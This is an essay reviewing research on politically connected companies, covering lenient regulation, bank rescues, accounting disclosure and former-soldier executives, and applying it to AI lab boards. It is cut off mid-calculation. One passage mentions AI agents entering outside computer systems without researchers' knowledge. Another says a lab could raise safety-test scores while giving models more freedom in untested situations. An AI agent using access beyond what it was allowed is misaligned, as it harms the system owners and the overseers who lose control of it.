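In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investigators concluded that the political influence of the mine's operator, Massey Energy, had helped to weaken the federal regulator's oversight. In *Mining for Favors*, Shcherbakova (2021) examined whether influence has similar effects across the industry. Her data cover US mines from 2000 to 2018 but do not include Massey. She measured influence by whether a mine owner reported lobbying on mine safety laws, not by whether its directors had political connections.

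Mining companies that lobbied had more inspections, citations and deaths than those that did not. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lobbying, because larger companies and companies in trouble with the regulator have more reason to lobby. Shcherbakova therefore used an instrument, a factor that makes a company more likely to lobby but affects its safety record only through lobbying. Her instrument was whether a member of Congress from a state where the company owned mines sat on the House or Senate committee that oversees workplace safety. Such a seat raised the probability of lobbying by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 14.5 percent. Seats on 15 other committees had no clear effect on lobbying. Mining companies probably weren't placing allies on the workplace safety committees, because few members wanted to join them.

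She then followed enforcement from the inspector's visit to the payment of the fine.

| Stage of enforcement | Estimated effect of lobbying |
|---|---|
| Inspections | No detectable change |
| Citations for violations | 29 percent fewer per inspection |
| Fines set by the regulator | No detectable change |
| Fines that the company contests | Average reduction rises from 28 to 61 percent |
| Payment | Share of fines paid falls by about 10 percentage points |

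Together, these effects cut a company's expected cost of breaking the rules by about 30 percent, or $26,700 a quarter. Companies gained the most when they contested their fines before administrative law judges. These judges get their posts through examinations and hold them for life, which is supposed to protect them from political pressure. But the regulator's representative has to present the evidence against the company, and Shcherbakova suggests that this representative may treat the company leniently if members of Congress have been pressuring the agency.

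She also reports that death rates rose by 40 percent after companies lobbied, from about 1.0 to 1.4 per million hours worked, but the size of this increase is not reliable. She estimated it after transforming the death rate with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but leaves small ones almost unchanged. Changes in the transformed rate can be read as percentages only when the rate is large, and its average in her data was 0.027. Her estimate of 0.318 is therefore closer to an extra 0.3 deaths per million hours on an average of about 0.03, which would be a more than tenfold increase and is hard to believe.

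Shcherbakova's conclusions depend on the instrument. Without it, lobbying had no relationship with death rates and brought companies no clear savings. She argues that members of Congress intervene only when asked, but a mine owner could ask a friendly representative on the committee for help without hiring a lobbyist, which would make the instrument invalid. Her study is reasonable evidence that influence lowers penalties in the United States, but weak evidence that it increases miners' deaths.

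### Lower penalties for polluters

*Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021) found that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced the Clean Air Act more leniently against politically connected companies, but found no sign that those companies behaved worse. The study measured connections by companies' campaign contributions to politicians in close elections, which serve the same purpose here as in the research on state contracts.

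The EPA investigated connected and unconnected companies at similar rates, but took less enforcement action against the connected ones and imposed lower penalties on them. These differences were larger where the politician could influence the regulator, and where the company was more important to the politician. But connected companies did not emit more of the regulated pollutants. Perhaps this is because emissions depend largely on a plant's equipment, which few owners would replace just because a politician they supported won an election.

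Leniency therefore does not always make a company behave worse, and its timing may be part of the reason. In both American studies, officials inspected or investigated influential companies about as often as others, and most of the leniency came later. In China, connected companies seem to have faced little enforcement until someone died. A company that expects inspectors to find its faults may maintain its standards even if it can negotiate a smaller fine. Three studies of different industries cannot establish this, but it would explain why only the Chinese study found solid evidence of harm.

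*Politically connected polluters under smog* (Yuhua Wang, 2015) is more relevant to directors, because it counts a Chinese company as connected if a board member had worked or still worked for the local government. When thick smog covered much of China in January 2013, investors had reason to expect a crackdown on polluters. Wang compared the abnormal returns of 42 connected and 30 unconnected polluters over 21 trading days and concluded that connections were worth about 1 percent.

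The data barely support this. Connected polluters did better on only 10 of the 21 days, and the difference was statistically significant at the 10 percent level on two of them. Chance alone would produce about two such results in 21 tests. Even a clear result would only have shown that investors expected leniency, since the study did not measure inspections, fines or pollution.

### Directors, country and hidden deaths

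None of these studies isolates the effect of politically connected outside directors on safety. Fisman and Wang come closest, but they pooled chairmen and vice-chairmen with chief executives and their deputies. An outside director might win leniency as easily as an executive could, since that takes only influence with officials, but would have less say over whether the company then skimps on safety. A chief executive can cut the safety budget directly, while an outside director has to persuade the rest of the board. Any effect directors have on deaths should therefore be smaller than that of executives.

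The connections in the Chinese study were also unusually direct. A former vice-mayor had often worked in the same city as the safety inspectors, whose local boards might depend on officials with a strong interest in economic growth. The nearest American equivalent would be a company hiring a former head of the agency that inspects it. Paul Nakasone led an intelligence agency and a military command, neither of which is a safety regulator. Whether AI labs face any inspections that a director could soften is a separate question. The American studies suggest that companies can also obtain leniency in a country with stronger enforcement, so the finding about leniency carries over better than the one about deaths.

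Connected companies may find it easier to hide deaths, in which case the true gap in death rates is larger than the measured one. Reporting bias would exaggerate the gap only if connected companies attracted more attention and so had to report more honestly. Fisman and Wang checked for bias by looking at accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to conceal. These were more than three times as common at connected companies. The gap in death rates was small in coal mining, where remote sites make it easier to hide a death. Both results suggest that hidden deaths make the overall estimate too low, if they distort it at all.

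### Changing what regulators gain and lose

If leniency comes from regulators' incentives, governments can try to change those incentives without banning companies from hiring former officials. China's promotion rules are the best evidence that this works, but they also gave officials a reason to hide deaths. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) studied the "death ceilings" that the central government set for each province. Exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. The number of reported deaths changed sharply at the ceiling, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures. Some of the reported fall in deaths at connected companies may therefore be false, especially if those companies could more easily get officials to help hide deaths. The check on larger accidents does not settle this, because it tested the overall link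 between connections and deaths, not the effect of the promotion rules.

Companies may also have found other uses for their connections. In provinces with the promotion rules, connected companies were about 15 percentage points less likely than unconnected ones to be fined for pollution, while elsewhere there was almost no difference. Fisman and Wang interpret this as a shift from avoiding safety rules to avoiding environmental ones. Such a shift would also explain why companies kept hiring former officials and why connected companies stayed more profitable, though Fisman and Wang's model had predicted the opposite. The explanation is plausible, but they added it after seeing the results, and the shift is not statistically significant in the within-firm comparison.

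Tulane University's *New study shows politically connected firms receive preferential treatment from EPA* reports that Heitz proposed steadier long-term funding for the EPA and laws that say more explicitly which violations lead to enforcement. Explicit rules leave officials less room to do favours. In US mining, the regulator already sets fines largely by formula, and Shcherbakova found no detectable effect of lobbying on the fines it set. Companies that lobbied gained most when they contested those fines before judges, who could decide how much to reduce them.

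## Risk-taking by politically connected banks

Lenient enforcement reduces the penalties a company can expect for breaking safety rules, and the prospect of a rescue reduces its expected losses from failure because the state would bear part of them. Politically connected companies may have better reason than others to expect a rescue. Most of the evidence on how expected rescues affect risk-taking comes from banks. A bank's failure, like a serious accident at an AI lab, can hurt people who had no say in the risk, and governments have often rescued banks to prevent that. Banks also publish detailed accounts, so researchers can measure their risk in several ways, though the measures do not always agree.

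### How an expected rescue encourages risk

People take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a bank has $10 from shareholders and $90 from lenders, who want only to get $90 back on average. The bank can make safe loans that pay back $104, or risky loans that pay back either $120 or $80 with equal probability. The risky loans are the worse investment because they pay back only $100 on average.

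With the safe loans, shareholders keep $14. If the state is certain to repay the lenders when the bank cannot, the lenders will accept $90 for the risky loans too, and shareholders get on average

½ × (120 − 90) + ½ × 0 = $15.

Shareholders therefore prefer the risky loans, which cost the state $5 on average. If there were no chance of a rescue, lenders who could see what the bank was doing would demand $100 when the loans paid off, to make up for getting only $80 when they did not. The shareholders' average payoff would then fall to $10, and they would choose the safe loans.

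Between these extremes, suppose that the state makes up any shortfall on the $90 with probability *p*. Lenders then demand 100 − 10*p* dollars when the loans pay off, and shareholders get on average

½ × (120 − (100 − 10*p*)) = 10 + 5*p*.

This exceeds the $14 from the safe loans only if a rescue is more than 80 percent likely. A political connection would change the bank's decision if it raised the chance of a rescue from 60 to 85 percent, but not from 20 to 45 percent.

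Protection can also make a bank more careful, because a bank that expects to survive has future profits to lose. The value of those profits is called charter value. If charter value is $4 and shareholders lose it when the bank fails, they prefer the safe loans, worth 14 + 4 = $18 to them, to the risky ones, worth 15 + ½ × 4 = $17, even when the state fully protects the lenders. So we cannot determine from theory alone whether connected banks take more risk.

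### Connected directors and the 2008 rescue

In October 2008 the US government set up the Capital Purchase Program, which invested $204.9 billion in 707 financial institutions by the end of 2009. Banks had to apply, so researchers could see which ones officials approved or refused. *The Politics of Government Investment* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011) studied 529 publicly traded banks, leaving out eight very large ones that received money at the start. Of the 529 banks, 424 applied and 337 won approval.

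| Connection | Share of banks | Increase in the chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| A director who had worked at a banking regulator, the Treasury or Congress | 29.9 percent | 9.1 percentage points |
| Headquarters in the district of a member of two House finance subcommittees | 23.4 percent | 6.3 percentage points |
| Lobbying on banking, finance or bankruptcy | 6.8 percent | 7.6 percentage points |
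| Donations to members of those subcommittees | 5.1 percent | 5.0 percentage points |

These estimates control for a bank's size, capital, earnings and other financial traits. The figures for lobbying and donations show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in spending relative to the bank's size, so they are not directly comparable with the other two.

Before those adjustments, officials refused 14 percent of the applicants with a connected director and 23 percent of the others. Because banks that recruit former officials might just be better run, the two economists also looked at banks that had a connected director in 2006–2007 but not in 2008–2009. They found no significant advantage for these banks, which suggests that the connection itself mattered, unless the banks had also become worse in the meantime.

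A legislator can help a bank in ways a director cannot. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, acknowledged writing a provision into the rescue law to help OneUnited, a Boston bank that had run out of capital. OneUnited received about $12 million and then missed all its dividend payments to the Treasury in 2009 and 2010.

Connected recipients did about as well as unconnected ones before the rescue and worse afterwards. A one-standard-deviation increase in an index of all four connections was associated with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in quarterly return on assets and 1.2 percentage points in quarterly share returns relative to the market. Duchin and Sosyura conclude that political influence made the government's investments less efficient. Connected banks might also have taken bigger risks that turned out badly, but Duchin and Sosyura did not measure risk-taking.

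It does show that a connected director can make a rescue more likely, which moral hazard requires. But the increase of nine percentage points is modest. In the example above, it would change the decision only at a bank that already thought its chance of rescue was close to 80 percent.

### Safer ratios and riskier loans

In a companion study, *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) examined what banks did after officials approved them. They compared 329 approved banks with 87 refused ones, whether or not the banks had political connections. Their mortgage data cover nearly all US applications from 2006 to 2010, including those that banks turned down, so they could tell a bank that had become less cautious from one that was getting riskier applicants.

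| Measure | Change at approved banks, relative to refused banks |
|---|---|
| Capital as a share of assets | Up 13.6 percent |
| Lending rate on mortgage applications that were large for the borrower's income | Up 4.9 percentage points |
| Holdings of risky securities | Up 6.8 percent |
| Holdings of low-risk securities | Down 11.2 percent |
| Risk of default | Up 21.4 percent |
| Beta, the share's sensitivity to the market | Up 11.9 percent |

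Approved banks look safer in the first row, which is close to what regulators watched. The regulators' main ratio divides a bank's capital by its assets, after giving each class of asset a fixed weight for risk. Suppose a bank has $10 of capital and $100 of mortgages, and mortgages carry a weight of one half. Its ratio is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent. If it receives $1.50 of capital from the government and replaces its mortgages with much riskier ones, the ratio rises to 11.5 ÷ 50, or 23 percent. The approved banks made most of their shifts toward riskier assets within asset classes, so the shifts did not show up in the ratios. Loan losses rose later, which showed that the added risk was real.

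Some banks won approval but never took the money, and their risk rose by about as much as that of the banks that did, so the extra capital was probably not the main cause. Duchin and Sosyura suggest instead that approval led banks to expect the government to protect them again. Moral hazard would also explain why the approved banks favoured investments that would do badly in a general downturn, when a government is more likely to step in than when a single bank gets into trouble.

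Some of the gap may exist because refused banks, which were often weaker, had to cut their risk, making approved banks look bolder by comparison. Matching banks on their financial condition produced similar results, but the two economists could not match on the confidential ratings that regulators had seen. The volume of lending barely changed in this study, whereas Li (2013) found that the rescue money significantly increased it. If Li is right, approved banks were at least partly doing what the government wanted.

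The two studies by Duchin and Sosyura give a rough idea of how much risk a connected director adds by this route. A director raised the chance of approval by 9.1 percentage points, and approval raised default risk by 21.4 percent, so the expected increase is

0.091 × 21.4 percent = 1.9 percent.

This assumes that approval had the same effect on banks with connected directors as on other banks. It also leaves out anything banks did before the crisis because they expected a rescue.

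### Senators and borrowing before the crisis

Kostovetsky (2015), in *Political capital and moral hazard*, looked at that earlier behaviour. He measured connections by geography, including whether a financial company was in a state with a senator on the Senate Banking Committee. Connected companies relied more on borrowed money (higher leverage), and their shares had higher volatility and beta. Before 2008 they were also more likely to increase their leverage when local house prices rose.

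During the crisis, companies with higher leverage did worse, but companies with a senator on the committee were less likely to go bankrupt and had slightly better share returns. Connected companies seem to have borrowed more in good times and received some protection in bad ones, as moral hazard predicts. Geography also reduces the selection problem, since few banks move their headquarters to follow a senator. Some of the problem remains, because senators from states with large financial industries have more reason to want a seat on the Banking Committee.

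The study is about legislators, not directors. A former official on the board might give a bank some of the protection a senator would, but could also object to its loans.

Lenient regulators might explain the extra leverage just as well as an expected rescue does. *Does Political Influence Distort Banking Regulation?* (Papadimitri, Pasiouras and colleagues) found that between 2000 and 2015, US banks were less likely to face formal enforcement action if a legislator from their state chaired a congressional committee on banking. However, Werger (2016) tested more directly whether expected government support matters, and found that banks that seemed more likely to be rescued had higher leverage and riskier assets.

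*Banks, Political Capital, and Growth* uses close US congressional elections, so its evidence depends less on where banks are. It reports that banks that gained political influence after these elections eased their lending terms, especially for riskier firms. Regional output grew faster for a while, mainly because fewer struggling businesses had to restructure rather than because productivity rose. Here too, the banks' connections were with elected politicians.

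Kostovetsky's findings also suggest a possible bias in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*. Duchin and Sosyura used banks' location-based ties to members of the House finance committees as an instrument for approval. If such ties encourage risk-taking in other ways, estimates that use the instrument will overstate the effect of approval on risk. They got similar results without the instrument, so their conclusion does not depend on it.

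### Former ministers and central bankers on bank boards

Braun and Raddatz's study of bank directors, *Banking on Politics*, is the main evidence that politically connected banks are not always riskier. They compared the names of 10,829 politicians with those of 62,981 bankers in 146 countries and found 218 matches. The politicians were cabinet members, central bank governors and financial regulators who held office between 1996 and 2005.

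Only 1 percent of US banks were connected by this measure, whereas Duchin and Sosyura found 30 percent by counting former staff of regulators, the Treasury and Congress. The narrower definition includes former central bank governors such as Ben Bernanke but not former intelligence chiefs such as Paul Nakasone.

Braun and Raddatz then compared connected and unconnected banks within each country, using accounts from the end of 2004 and adjusting for bank size. Connected banks' own capital was higher by about 2 percent of assets. Their annual loan losses were lower by about half a percent of loans, and their return on assets was higher by about 0.6 percentage points. The capital comparison covers 3,311 banks, but the loan-loss comparison covers only 1,176.

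The finding on capital is the opposite of Kostovetsky's on leverage, and charter value may explain why. If political connections make a bank consistently more profitable, its owners have more to lose from a failure. Braun and Raddatz suspect that the profits come from favourable rules. Regulation tended to favour banks more in countries where banks had more political connections, though this relationship was not significant when countries with no matches were included. Banks in the more connected countries also lent less to private borrowers relative to the size of the economy. Connected banks might therefore be safe for their owners but still harm everyone else. The study cannot establish, however, that the connections caused either the favourable regulation or the lower lending.

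Former ministers may also have chosen banks that were already safe and profitable, since the board data mostly date from December 2005, a year after the accounts. Braun and Raddatz reply that former politicians would then cluster in the best banks, whereas a bank's results were only weakly related to the share of politicians on its board. This is a weak test, though, because with 218 matches worldwide, few banks can have had more than one.

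Another limitation is that the loan losses are from 2004, when house prices were rising in many countries and borrowers in difficulty could often refinance or sell. Risky mortgages can look sound for years under those conditions, so losses from 2008 to 2010 would have been a much better test of the connected banks. Their higher capital is more reassuring, but the banks approved for the American rescue also had more capital, yet were more likely to default.

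### Connected firms outside banking

Few companies outside banking can count on a rescue, so any effect of political connections on their risk-taking may have a different cause. *Political institutions, connectedness, and corporate risk-taking* (Boubakri, Mansi and Saffar, 2013) examined a large sample of non-financial firms in 77 countries between 1988 and 2008 and found that connected firms took more risk. Firms in countries with sound political institutions also took more risk, which suggests that the risk was often healthy. Owners who do not fear that officials will seize their profits have more reason to build a new factory or develop an uncertain product, and a friend in government may offer similar reassurance where institutions are weak.

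Investors, however, seem to regard connected firms as safer. Boubakri, Guedhami and colleagues (2012) found in *Political Connections and the Cost of Equity Capital* that shareholders accept a lower expected return from them. If connected firms do take more risk, shareholders may think that someone else will bear part of the losses. They may also just expect steadier sales to the government.

By contrast, *Corporate strategy, political contributions and corporate risk-taking* reports that firms that donated to politicians had lower risk, both from the market as a whole and from the company itself. This may be because large, stable companies can more easily afford to donate.

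### When a connection leads to more risk

Connected banks seem most likely to take extra risk when they expect the state to cover their losses. A connection may make a bank more careful if it mainly brings steady profits that failure would end. The same former official could have either effect at different times. A bank with valuable future profits has reason to protect them, but if it nears failure, those profits are worth little and a gamble becomes more attractive.

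The rules on rescues have also changed since most of these data were collected. A 2010 US law gave regulators the power to impose losses on a failing bank's unsecured creditors, to reduce the expectation of a bailout. If creditors believe that regulators will use this power, a connected director should now encourage less risk. The evidence from American banks would apply poorly to AI labs if people don't expect a government to rescue them.

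Directors' own judgement could also affect how much risk a bank takes. None of these studies include data on what former officials said or how they voted in board meetings, so they cannot separate the effect of that judgement from the effect of the protection a director brings. Research linking chief executives with military backgrounds to lower investment suggests that a retired officer, for example, might be more cautious than other directors.

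Researchers also need to measure the right risk. A bank can hold more capital while making worse loans. Similarly, an AI lab could improve its scores on standard safety tests while giving its models more freedom to act in situations the tests do not cover. To find out whether the lab had become safer, a director would have to ask about those situations too.

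## Accounting quality and disclosure at connected firms

Directors rely on managers to tell them about risks, and regulators and the public usually learn less than directors do. Political connections could therefore weaken safety oversight by making a company less open, even if the connected directors are careful. Researchers rarely see what managers tell a board, so they study what companies publish, mainly audited accounts and voluntary profit forecasts. These studies find that connected companies do worse on both, though few look at directors alone.

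### Profit booked before the cash arrives

Suppose a company delivers $100 of software in December and the customer pays in March. The company counts the $100 as income in December, when it did the work, although it has no cash yet. Accountants call the difference between profit and cash an accrual. Accruals generally make accounts more informative, but they require judgement. Some customers never pay, so managers have to estimate how much of the $100 to count, and managers who want a good year can be optimistic. If customers pay less than estimated, the loss reduces the next year's profit.

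Chaney, Faccio and Parsley (2010), in *The quality of accounting information in politically connected firms*, used accruals to compare 209 connected companies with 4,745 others in 19 countries. For each company and year, they calculated

unexplained accruals = actual accruals − accruals predicted from sales growth, profitability and the economy,

as a percentage of the company's assets. Accruals quality is high when this figure is steady. A company whose unexplained accruals are 3 percent every year gets a perfect score, because investors can learn to allow for the 3 percent. If the figures over five years are 6, −6, 6, −6 and 0 percent, the standard deviation is 6, and investors will struggle to tell a good year from a generous estimate.

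From 2001 to 2005 the average standard deviation was 5.8 at connected companies and 5.2 at the others. Connected companies tend to be large, and large companies usually have steadier accruals, so the raw gap probably understates the difference. After adjusting for size, swings in sales and cash flow, and conditions in each country, Chaney and colleagues estimated the gap at

0.647 ÷ 5.229 = 12 percent

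of the sample average. Allowing for concentrated ownership reduced it to about 10 percent. The gap was no larger in corrupt countries than in clean ones, so weak institutions do not seem to explain it. But the estimate lost statistical significance when they left out either Japan or the United Kingdom, and only 13 of the connected companies were American.

Companies with bad accounts might seek political connections, rather than connections making their accounts worse. Chaney and colleagues tested this on 74 companies that formed a connection between 1990 and 2001, and found that poor accruals quality beforehand did not make a connection more likely. This evidence against selection is helpful but limited, because the sample is small and they did not report whether the same companies' accounts got worse afterwards.

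### Do lenders punish poor accounts?

Lenders normally charge more when they cannot trust a borrower's figures. Among unconnected companies, each additional point of variation in accruals went with an interest rate 0.169 percentage points higher, so a company whose accruals varied by 3 points more paid about half a percentage point extra. For connected companies, the figure was

0.169 − 0.217 = −0.048,

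which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chaney and colleagues conclude that connected companies can afford to neglect their accounts because lenders do not penalise them. State-owned banks may be under political pressure to lend cheaply, or lenders may expect the government to rescue a connected borrower. Lenders might also have private information that makes the published accounts less important.

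This result is much weaker than the one on accruals. In the simple averages, companies with worse accounts paid more than companies with better ones by almost the same amount whether they were connected (1.41 percentage points) or not (1.35 points). The apparent exemption shows up only after statistical adjustment, and it disappears when the researchers measure accruals over ten years instead of five. Their separate test on bonds included only 23 connected companies.

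### Political spending and undetected fraud

Companies also have less reason to keep honest accounts if regulators are slow to catch dishonest ones. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices company accounts. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-term ties to politicians through campaign contributions and lobbying were less likely to face SEC enforcement, and received lower penalties when they did. Contributions to politicians who were well placed to pressure the SEC had more effect than other contributions.

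Yu and Yu (2011), in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, studied large frauds detected between 1998 and 2004. Companies that lobbied escaped detection for an average of 117 days longer than companies that did not, and regulators were 38 percent less likely to detect them. The true effect could be larger, since the sample excludes undetected frauds. However, fraudulent companies spent 77 percent more on lobbying than honest ones, perhaps because they had something to hide. If the companies with the most elaborate frauds lobbied the most, their frauds would have taken longer to uncover anyway.

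Both studies measure spending rather than board seats. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) raises the further objection that political influence on the SEC may reflect what voters want rather than what connected companies want. For example, officials might treat a large employer leniently to protect jobs, and large employers also tend to lobby.

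### Former politicians and regulators on boards

*Former members of the US Congress and fraud enforcement* does measure board seats, and its findings are similar. Fraud stayed undetected for longer at companies with former members of Congress on their boards, and those companies paid lower penalties when caught. The SEC was also less likely to take accounting enforcement action against these companies after shareholders sued them over fraud. The results held after the researchers controlled for lobbying and campaign contributions, so the directors seem to have an effect beyond that of political spending. They could be influencing officials or giving good advice on how to handle an investigation.

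Germany is a more extreme case because its accounting enforcement panel let senior regulators sit on the boards of listed companies while still in office. *Does Industry Employment of Active Regulators Weaken Oversight?* (2022) found that companies were less likely to face enforcement after they appointed one of these regulators. Their accounts seem to have become worse, so better reporting probably doesn't explain the drop in enforcement. Auditors were more likely to qualify their opinions, meaning they would not fully vouch for the figures, and unexplained accruals that raised profits were higher.

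The German result applies only loosely to Paul Christiano, who had left the government before he joined OpenAI's board and so did not have a sitting regulator's conflict of interest. Former regulators may still keep some influence for a while. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that when SEC staff questioned a company's filings, the company had about 32 percent lower odds of amending them if it used former SEC lawyers as outside counsel. The result came from lawyers who had left the SEC more recently. The researchers attribute this to familiarity with former colleagues, but recent leavers also know current SEC practice best, and the lawyers studied were advisers rather than directors.

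The main evidence against a captured SEC also comes from comment letters, which SEC staff send when they review a company's filings and want an explanation or a correction. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found that politically connected companies received more of these reviews than other companies, and that the reviews covered more issues and involved more senior staff. If the SEC were simply protecting connected companies, we would expect it to scrutinize their filings less.

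However, connected companies can receive both closer reviews and lighter enforcement. Staff may catch errors early enough for these companies to correct them and avoid a penalty, which would be good for investors. Alternatively, staff may do their work properly, only for more senior officials to decline to prosecute. In US mining and air pollution, influential companies also faced about as many inspections or investigations as others but were treated more leniently afterwards. The evidence on reviews makes it less likely that connected companies escape notice, but does not rule out favours at the penalty stage.

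### Fewer voluntary forecasts

The SEC can punish a company for a false statement in its accounts, but many useful disclosures are optional. Hung, Kim and Li (2018), in *Political connections and voluntary disclosure*, counted how often 208 connected and 11,466 unconnected companies in 24 countries forecast their own earnings between 2002 and 2004. Connected companies issued an average of 0.25 forecasts a year, 47 percent fewer than the average of 0.47 for unconnected companies, before adjusting for other differences between the companies. Some scholars had expected the opposite, because the public watches connected companies closely.

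After adjusting for other differences, including which companies tend to become connected, they put the gap at 77.4 percent. The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Their model uses log(1 + forecasts), and the estimated effect is −0.457. Applied to a company with the unconnected average of 0.474 forecasts, it gives

(1 + 0.474) × *e*^−0.457 − 1 = −0.07,

and no company can issue fewer than zero forecasts. In a separate analysis without the correction for selection, the gap was only about a third as large on the same scale.

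That separate analysis is the most persuasive part of the study because it uses elections between 2004 and 2010 to see what happens when companies lose their connections. After a change of president or ruling party, connected companies issued more forecasts relative to unconnected companies in the same country, by enough to close the earlier gap. The increase appeared only after the election, and it did not occur when the same people stayed in power. Connected companies also explained 34 percent of their forecasts, up from 17 percent, but the forecasts became less precise.

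Hung and colleagues assumed that every change of government damaged a company's political connections. Some companies must have had connections to the incoming government, but this should have made the effect harder to find. It therefore seems likely that political connections reduced voluntary disclosure.

The finding may not extend to retired officials. Hung and colleagues used the same list of connected companies as Chaney and colleagues. The list generally includes a company only if a large shareholder or someone in a top post, such as the chief executive or chairman, was a sitting politician or had close ties to one. It leaves out the oil-services company Halliburton, although Dick Cheney, who ran it from 1995 to 2000, had been a congressman and defence secretary. Paul Nakasone and Chris Liddell probably would not count either.

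### Why connected firms might disclose less, or more

Connected companies may keep their affairs obscure to hide political favours, or because insiders want to keep the gains for themselves. They may also be careless, since they have less to fear from investors, courts and regulators. Closer public attention should make them more open, because a company that newspapers suspect of corruption has reason to show that it is clean. Hung and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by checking where the gap in forecasts was largest.

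| Gap was larger in | Than in | Ratio of the two gaps | How they interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with more efficient stock markets | Countries with less efficient ones | 5.7 | Connected companies depend less on outside investors |
| Industries with frequent lawsuits, including software | Other industries | 2.0 | Connected companies fear lawsuits less |
| Less corrupt countries | More corrupt countries | 4.8 | Hiding favours is not the main motive |
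| Companies with low research spending for their industry | Companies with high research spending | 1.6 | Secure government business makes it less costly to reveal secrets |

The result on corruption is weaker than it looks. If companies hid favours, the gap in disclosure between connected and unconnected companies should be largest where favours are most common, but in many of those countries hardly any company issues forecasts. Malaysia supplied about a quarter of the observations on connected companies, and companies there averaged 0.01 forecasts a year, so a connected company could not issue many fewer than an unconnected one. The same problem affects the comparison of stock markets. The comparison of industries is better evidence that connected companies fear exposure less, since Hung and colleagues adjusted for differences between countries.

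Some evidence supports the idea that public attention encourages openness. Guedhami, Pittman and Saffar (2014) found that connected companies were more likely to hire one of the largest international audit firms, which they interpreted as a way to reassure outside investors. But a large auditor can also pay damages if the accounts are wrong, so the choice may have more to do with insurance than with openness. *A review of the influence of political connections on management’s decision*, which covers 46 studies from outside the United States, found mixed effects on earnings manipulation and companies' reporting policies.

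Reduced fear of exposure fits the evidence best overall. It would explain why connected companies had worse accounts even in countries with little corruption, and why they disclosed more after losing their political connections. But companies that fear exposure less can also hide favours more safely, so both motives may contribute.

### From company accounts to AI safety tests

Financial reports are an imperfect guide to what an AI lab would disclose about an incident or a worrying test result. Accounting standards define a sale and when a company may record it, and an outside auditor checks the records. Many bad estimates are exposed within a year or two, when the cash received differs from the estimate. AI incidents have no equally settled definition, and labs choose many of their own tests. If a lab leaves out a bad result, there may be no later event, such as a missed payment, that reveals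 the omission.

A lab may also not know what there is to disclose. A finance department can at least look up the sales it has recorded, but OpenAI's researchers were unaware that the company's agents were entering outside computer systems. A lab that reports few incidents may therefore have safe models or poor monitoring, just as a company in China with no violation report could be safe or have a lenient inspector.

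Voluntary earnings forecasts resemble safety reports more closely than audited accounts do, because a company can often withhold them without breaking a rule. If this resemblance holds, political connections should affect safety reports more than they affect audited accounts. But there can be better reasons to withhold information about an AI model than about profits. Details of a security weakness can help attackers, and Anthropic redacted evidence from an outside review because, it said, the evidence could help other developers work faster. The number of reports is also a poor measure of their quality, since a lab could publish hundreds of pages and omit the most important test.

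A company can also tell the public less while its board learns more. A former intelligence chief, for example, might want less public disclosure of a weakness but insist that managers tell the board everything. None of these studies could detect this, because they measured only what companies told outsiders or what regulators did about it. To detect it at an AI lab, a researcher would need to know when staff discovered each incident, when the board heard about it, and when the company told anyone else.

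## Former soldiers as chief executives and directors

Most research on politically connected companies is about what a person's contacts are worth and leaves out how that person behaves in meetings. Researchers who study former soldiers have tried to measure behaviour by comparing how people with and without military service run or monitor companies. A retired officer on an AI lab's board might insist on hearing about every failed test, regardless of any influence he or she had at the Pentagon. The studies of chief executives do more to separate the effect of service from earlier differences between people who served and people who did not, but the studies of directors are more directly about the work of boards.

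### Chief executives who had served

*Military CEOs* (Benmelech and Frydman, 2014) followed 4,013 chief executives of 2,402 large US companies between 1980 and 2006. The share who had served in the armed forces fell from 59 percent to 6.2 percent as the generations of the Second World War and the Korean War retired. The paper compared companies run by veterans with the rest, adjusting for industry, year, and traits of the company and the executive. Adjusting for age is essential because the veterans were older. The middle column below gives the results relative to the average company, and the last column gives those of a stricter test based on the Korean War draft.

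| Outcome | Companies with an ex-military chief executive | Korean War comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in buildings and equipment | 8.1 percent lower | 42 percent lower |
| Research and development | 10.7 percent lower | Also lower |
| Debt | 5.4 to 6.2 percent lower | No clear effect |
| Start of an alleged fraud | 70 percent less likely | No clear effect |

The first two rows bear directly on growth. If they held at an AI lab, an ex-military chief executive would spend less on data centres and research than another chief executive would. Lower spending would not necessarily make the lab safer, because the research budget also pays for testing models and learning how to control them. Benmelech and Frydman could not tell whether the lower investment was wise, and they found no clear difference in profitability, acquisitions or dividends. They also warn that they found effects on only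 four of the eight investment, financial and performance measures they tested, and that some of these effects could be due to chance. In the simple averages, companies with ex-military chief executives invested more, so the result depends on the adjustments for age, industry and year.

The fraud result comes from 132 shareholder lawsuits between 1994 and 2004 that alleged fraud. The estimated effect is large, and a business degree had no similar effect. But few companies commit fraud, so a small number of cases could change the estimate a lot.

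Ex-military chief executives also did better when their whole industry was in trouble. In years of unusually low industry profits, companies' market value relative to their assets fell by about 5 to 9 percent of its average, and having an ex-military chief executive offset about 70 percent of the fall. Former marines, whom the economists used as a rough stand-in for people who had seen combat, did no better than other veterans, which doesn't fit the usual explanation that soldiers learn to decide under pressure in combat. A slump in profits is also a different kind of crisis from an AI agent that has broken into someone else's computers.

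### What the draft can separate

People who choose the army may already be more cautious or more honest than others, in which case service itself would not explain why they behave differently as executives. The draft helps separate the two explanations because it took men who would not have volunteered, and it took more of them in some years than in others. Men born from 1931 to 1936 came of age around the time of the Korean War and were 15 to 20 percent more likely to have served than men born from 1937 to 1942. Birth year doesn't depend on temperament, so the two groups should have been about equally cautious before any of them served.

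In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of service = (older group's outcome − younger group's outcome) ÷ (older group's share who served − younger group's share who served).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the older group served and 30 percent of the younger group did, and that their companies invested 7.0 and 7.4 percent of assets. The estimated effect is

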